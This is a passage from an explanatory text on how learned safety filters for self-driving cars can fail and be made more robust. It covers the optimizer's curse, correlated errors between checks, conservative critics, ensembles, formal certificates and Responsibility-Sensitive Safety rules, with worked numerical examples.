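Decision analysts call a general form of this problem the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are each worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though the chosen option is worth 0.

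The effect grows with the number of options. The highest of 30 such estimates averages about 2.0, and the highest of 200 about 2.7. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an expected disappointment of 0.54, correcting the 0.22 in their original paper. Shared errors also reduce the effect, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which one is highest. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the 0.85 in the first example falls to 0.60.

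Under the two-score rule, the curse applies directly to the reward score, which will on average be too high for the chosen action. A related effect applies to the safety score, because an unsafe action can be chosen only if its safety score is too high. The search goes in order of reward score, so it tries the unsafe actions with the highest reward scores first.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which adjust each estimate using what was known beforehand. For a car, this means the safety network's approval should count for less when an action has an unusually high reward score. Suppose 90 per cent of candidate actions with very high reward scores are unsafe, compared with 10 per cent of ordinary candidates, and the network approves 1 per cent of unsafe actions and 99 per cent of safe ones. About 1 in 900 approved ordinary actions would then be unsafe, compared with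 1 in 12 approved actions with very high reward scores. A designer could therefore require a higher safety score for actions with very high reward scores, though this would block some good opportunities to overtake.

### Where the errors come from

Errors in the safety score matter more than errors in the reward score. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which describes a method for learning from recorded data, explains that wrong reward estimates do no harm as long as they rank the actions correctly. When the car is behind the truck, adding 0.2 to every reward score would not change which action it chooses. But the car compares the safety score with a fixed number, so raising the score of "change left now" by 0.029, from 0.970 to 0.999, is enough to send the car into the path of faster traffic.

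The safety network can be wrong in situations unlike its training data. A network trained on dry roads has learned how far a car travels while braking on dry asphalt. On ice it will still return a score, such as 0.9995, with no indication that the score is unreliable.

The safety network can also be wrong when the situation is familiar but the action is rare in its training data. Recordings of careful drivers contain many lane changes with 80 metres of space behind, but hardly any with 30 metres and a fast car approaching. The network therefore has to extrapolate from large gaps to small ones. The reward search is likely to propose these rare actions, because careful drivers avoid dangerous moves even when they look rewarding.

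A wrong state produces wrong scores even from a perfect safety network. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four conditions had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface.
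- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The map and the perception system could each have prevented the crash, and both failed at the same pole. All 672 vehicles in the recall had the fault because they ran the same software. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

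Predictions of other road users' movements can fail in a similar way. In February 2024, Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after two minor collisions in Arizona, because the software could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle (FOX 26 Houston's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025)). In its report to NHTSA, Waymo said the chance of meeting vehicles in such a configuration was exceptionally low.

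Other drivers also react to the car, so their behaviour can change when its policy does. Suppose the human drivers in a data set entered small gaps only after the driver behind had slowed to let them in. A network trained on this data may learn that small gaps are safe, although they were safe only because the other driver slowed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes a similar argument about simulators. Even if a simulator predicts one driving policy's accident rate perfectly, a new policy may occasionally confuse human drivers by doing something odd, and the simulator may not model their confusion.

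### Whether two networks give two opinions

The reward network does not estimate safety, so it does not provide a second safety check. An error shared by both networks can be worse than an error in one. If perception misses the car in the left lane, that mistake can cause the reward network to rank the lane change first and the safety network to give it a score that passes the threshold.

The networks can share other weaknesses, such as errors in a shared state encoder, the software that condenses sensor data into a description of the scene. IBM trains its two networks on the same extracted rules, so a danger that appears in none of the rules is likely to be missing from both. If both networks learned in the same simulator, both will score actions as if real drivers brake as promptly as the simulated ones.

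A second safety check has the same problem. Suppose two checks each let through 1 per cent of unsafe actions, and an action has to pass both. If their errors are independent, only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of unsafe actions get through. If they fail on the same cases, the second check changes nothing and the rate stays at 1 per cent. For a correlation ρ between the errors, the rate is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

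The table applies this to the scene with 50 tempting unsafe trajectories, still assuming that errors on different trajectories are independent.

| Correlation between the two checks | Unsafe actions that pass both | Scenes with an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 22% |
| 1 | 1% | 39.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two networks' misses makes an unsafe action about ten times as likely to pass both checks as it would be if the checks were independent. Engineers would need about 30,000 unsafe test cases, with none passing both checks, to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.01 per cent of unsafe actions do so.

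Independence is attractive because it would greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. Proving this by driving would take about 30 billion miles. They propose instead that at least two independent sensing subsystems should be able to detect any object, and say that their overall design needs only about 100,000 hours of recorded data.

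Such a saving is possible because two independent subsystems that each make a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours will both err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can confirm that rate for each subsystem with about 95,000 hours of error-free data. But a correlation of only 0.001 between the errors would make double failures about 33 times as common. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the subsystems to use different kinds of sensor, which makes shared errors less likely, though heavy rain can still degrade cameras and lidar together.

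### Training a critic to overestimate danger

A designer who expects errors can try to make them cautious ones. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure F. They added a term to the usual training error:

training loss = ½ × (F − target)² + α × (average F for recorded actions − average F for the policy's actions)

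Training minimizes this loss. The first term pulls F towards the ordinary estimate from experience. The second term lowers the loss when the critic gives high failure estimates to actions the current policy would choose and low ones to actions in the data. Its two averages cancel out if the policy chooses the same actions as the data contain, but if the policy favors actions that are not in the data, their failure estimates rise. The weight α sets the strength of this effect.

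This adds caution where the search for reward is most likely to find mistakes. But the term works on averages, so the critic can still underestimate the danger of a particular action.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues filtered the robot's actions much as Srinivasan and colleagues did, but they drew 100 actions from the policy and took the one with the lowest estimated danger. The lowest of 100 uncertain estimates is probably too low, so the optimizer's curse returns. Deliberately overestimating danger helps to offset it.

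In five simulated tasks that included navigation, walking and handling objects, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods.

A safety network that overestimates risk blocks some actions that are safe enough to allow. When the car is behind the truck, overestimating each action's risk by just 0.001 would block every action, so a level of caution that is modest for a walking robot can be too much for a car.

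Later work has tried to apply this caution more selectively. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost only for actions that are unsafe or missing from the data, keeping the average estimated cost of those actions above a set level. It also lowers the reward estimates. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, combine cautious cost estimates with a limit on the cost of exploring. They report good safety in tests that included simulated driving.

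Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* why critics underestimate danger. The bias is the reverse of overestimation in Q-learning, because a policy that breaks its cost limit shifts towards actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.02, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low. The lower of the two estimates will be 0.01 three times out of four and 0.03 otherwise, so its average is 0.015, which is 25% too low. The Bellman update then carries this error into the cost estimates for earlier decisions.

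To check this, Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two established methods with the average true cost over 1,000 runs. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments. Their remedy stores unsafe states from earlier runs and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. This greatly reduced violations while keeping the reward comparable, but it can only detect dangers similar to those the learner has already encountered.

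### Adding a margin for error

If engineers knew the largest possible error in the safety score, they could simply add it to the threshold. Li, Kim and Herbert prove this for the reachability score in *Safe Score Matching*, which an action passes at zero or above:

if |estimated S − true S| ≤ ε for every action checked, then estimated S ≥ ε implies true S ≥ 0

Suppose the estimated margin for "change left now" is 5 metres, as in the earlier example that assumes the safest continuation. If the estimate can be wrong by at most 2 metres, the true margin is at least 3 metres and the action is safe. If it can be wrong by 6 metres, the true margin could be as low as −1 metre, so the action has to be blocked.

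This bound holds for every action, so it also holds for the one that the search for reward picks out. A low average error would not guarantee that. Even without the added margin, an action that passed with a threshold of zero would have a true score no lower than −ε, so any unsafe action that passed would be only mildly unsafe.

With probabilities, there is much less room for a margin. An ε of 0.0005 raises the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9995, and waiting for a gap barely passes. An ε of 0.002 raises it to 1.001, which no action can reach.

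Finding ε is the harder problem. Li, Kim and Herbert assume the bound in their proof and say it is hard to know in general when one holds. Testing a million actions would reveal the largest error among them, but the search could still find an action with a larger error. Their experiments use no margin, so the good safety results for simulated aircraft and robots don't show that the margin works.

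### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. They tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they are guessing. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses this to make the cost estimate more cautious, by taking the average and adding a multiple of the spread. For a safety score, the spread is subtracted:

cautious score = average score − k × standard deviation

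Suppose five networks score the same action at 0.9996, 0.9994, 0.9970, 0.9998 and 0.9992. The average is 0.9990, which just reaches the threshold. The standard deviation is about 0.0010, so with k = 1 the cautious score is 0.9980 and the car rejects the action. The drawbacks are that the car has to run five networks instead of one and that the safe set is smaller.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that trains an ensemble of models to predict what happens after each action. It then trains a safety filter on these predictions, and penalises the filter as much for entering a region where the predictions are too uncertain as for reaching a failure. The robot explores with the filter on, and the data it collects make the predictions more reliable, so the next filter can allow more actions.

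In tests with a pole balanced on a cart and a simulated walking robot, the method cut failures during training by at least 99% compared with established methods. The filter starts out strict, so a car using it would avoid unfamiliar but harmless roads until it had collected data near them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) presents a similar filter, UNISafe, which steers robots away from situations its model cannot predict reliably.

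Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed this with a simulated car. They trained its prediction model on 1,500 drives on a normal surface, then added a slippery patch that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low everywhere, including on the patch, because all its members had learned the normal speed. UNISafe, which relies on this disagreement, let the car hit an obstacle. So did ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold by checking whether the safety network's scores are consistent with one another, which they can be even when they are based on the wrong surface.

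Cao and Bansal's software instead measures its prediction error at each step by comparing the state it predicted with the one it observes. It uses recent errors to draw a region around the next prediction and takes the lowest safety score in that region, much as IBM takes the lowest score across scenarios. If an error falls outside the region, later regions become larger. Accurate predictions shrink the regions, so the filter interferes less.

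On the slippery patch, the errors rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. Cao and Bansal also report that, in other simulations and on a real robot, their filter led to significantly fewer failures than earlier filters did.

This method can react only after a prediction has failed, so it helps most when there is still time to respond. A car that discovers ice during an emergency stop may have no better action available. The mathematical guarantee covers only how often prediction errors fall outside the region, not collisions. The method also compares its predictions with the observed state, so an object the sensors never detect produces no error.

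### Filters with a formal certificate

Testing can only sample the situations a filter might encounter, while a formal certificate is a proof that covers every situation in a mathematical model. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a filter whose form is simple enough to allow such a proof. The filter takes a proposed command and finds the closest command that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Reinforcement learning sets the numbers in those inequalities.

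The proof covers every state in a chosen safe region and every command that a controller might propose. It bounds how far the filtered command could take the system outside the region. If that bound is zero, a system that starts in the region is still there after one step, and by the same reasoning after every later step. Because this holds for every possible command, no search for reward can defeat the filter.

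Solving this problem exactly is hard in general, so Yin and colleagues suggest an easier, more cautious calculation. If it finds no way out of the region, the filter is certified as safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Yin and colleagues tested the filter on a cart with a pole, a simple moving object and a set of water tanks. The filter never broke the limits in any condition they tried, whereas an ordinary neural network used as a filter on the cart broke them in up to 9.56 per cent of steps. The filter also needed less computation than the network. However, they report violation rates, not a completed certificate, for these systems.

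The certificate also assumes that the system is linear, meaning that its next state is a fixed weighted sum of its current state and the command. The simulated cart with a pole was not linear, so the theorem does not cover it. The behaviour of tyres on a wet bend is not linear either, nor is that of a driver deciding whether to let the car in. The filter can learn without a model of the system, but the proof requires one, and nobody has an exact model of traffic.

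### Checking with explicit rules

A check made from written rules is not trained, so gaps in training data cannot affect it as they can a learned network. The best-known example for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built on five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly". The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident. They cannot rule out every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it.

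The safe following distance assumes that the vehicle in front brakes hard without warning. The car behind keeps accelerating during its reaction time and then brakes until it stops:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

The car behind travels at speed vᵣ and the vehicle in front at speed v_f. The car behind has reaction time ρ, accelerates at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at no less than b. The vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the vehicle in front needs. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

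The car and the truck ahead of it are both travelling at 22 metres per second. If the car reacts in 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 5 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the safe distance is 11 + 0.25 + 52.9 − 30.25 = 33.9 metres. The actual gap is 40 metres, so the car may stay where it is. The next table adds the two cars behind it, assuming their human drivers need a full second to react.

| Gap | Safe distance | Actual distance |
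|---|---|---|
| From the car to the truck in front | 33.9 m | 40 m |
| From the car behind to the self-driving car | 50.4 m | 25 m |
| From the car on the left to the self-driving car, if it changes lane now | 118.4 m | 30 m |

The rule clearly blocks "change left now". It does not block hard braking, because it makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe gap, as does the rule that Han and colleagues use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a car that also had to speed up for someone approaching from behind could face contradictory demands whenever the vehicle in front braked. With their definition, the software can check each neighbouring vehicle separately and apply the strictest limit.

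*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that a car obeying the rule never hits the vehicle in front, as long as that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than B. The paper also presents proofs for cars approaching each other. These proofs apply only if the assumed braking limits are correct. If the truck in front hits a stationary vehicle, it can stop far more sharply than its brakes allow. If a wet road limits the car's own braking to 4 m/s², the safe distance rises to 47.1 metres, and a gap of 40 metres is too small.

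Stricter values make the rule safer but slow the traffic. With an infinite B, the car assumes that every vehicle in front could stop instantly, and it would need to stay 64 metres behind the truck. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. The formula also needs correct distances and speeds, so if it shares a perception system with the safety network and that system misses the truck, both fail.

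A rule can also take over when a learned controller meets something unfamiliar. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) combines a learned controller with rule-based emergency braking for a left turn across oncoming traffic. The rules calculate whether the two vehicles will meet where their paths cross, and the car brakes if a collision would otherwise be inevitable. The braking therefore works the same way in situations the learned controller has never seen. The method performed well in simulation, but the only other vehicle was the oncoming one, so there was nothing behind the car to make braking dangerous.

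### Handcrafted and learned checks on a motorway

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a learned check adds anything to a handcrafted rule. A simulated car drove on a three-lane motorway and chose between eight combinations of speed and lane changes. The rule required a minimum gap to other vehicles, adjusted for relative speed. If an action broke the rule, the software made the car hold its speed, brake or brake hard, depending on the time to a collision.

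The learned part was a network that predicted traffic several steps ahead. If a predicted state broke the gap rule, the car received a large penalty during training. The network therefore detected likely violations of the same rule early and had no separate definition of danger.

After 3,500 training runs, Baheri and colleagues tested the cars 3,000 times in traffic of 6 to 24 vehicles. The car with both parts had significantly fewer collisions than the car with the handcrafted rule alone. Both cars still had collisions, more often in denser traffic. One explanation is that the rule is based only on the current gap, while other drivers can change lanes or speed a moment later.

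The experiment supports using the handcrafted rule and the learned predictor together, but it cannot show which is better, because no car used the predictor alone. Baheri and colleagues also trained the predictor in the same simulator they used for the tests. Other drivers would behave differently on a real motorway, and the predictor could make more errors in the very situations where the rule is not enough by itself.
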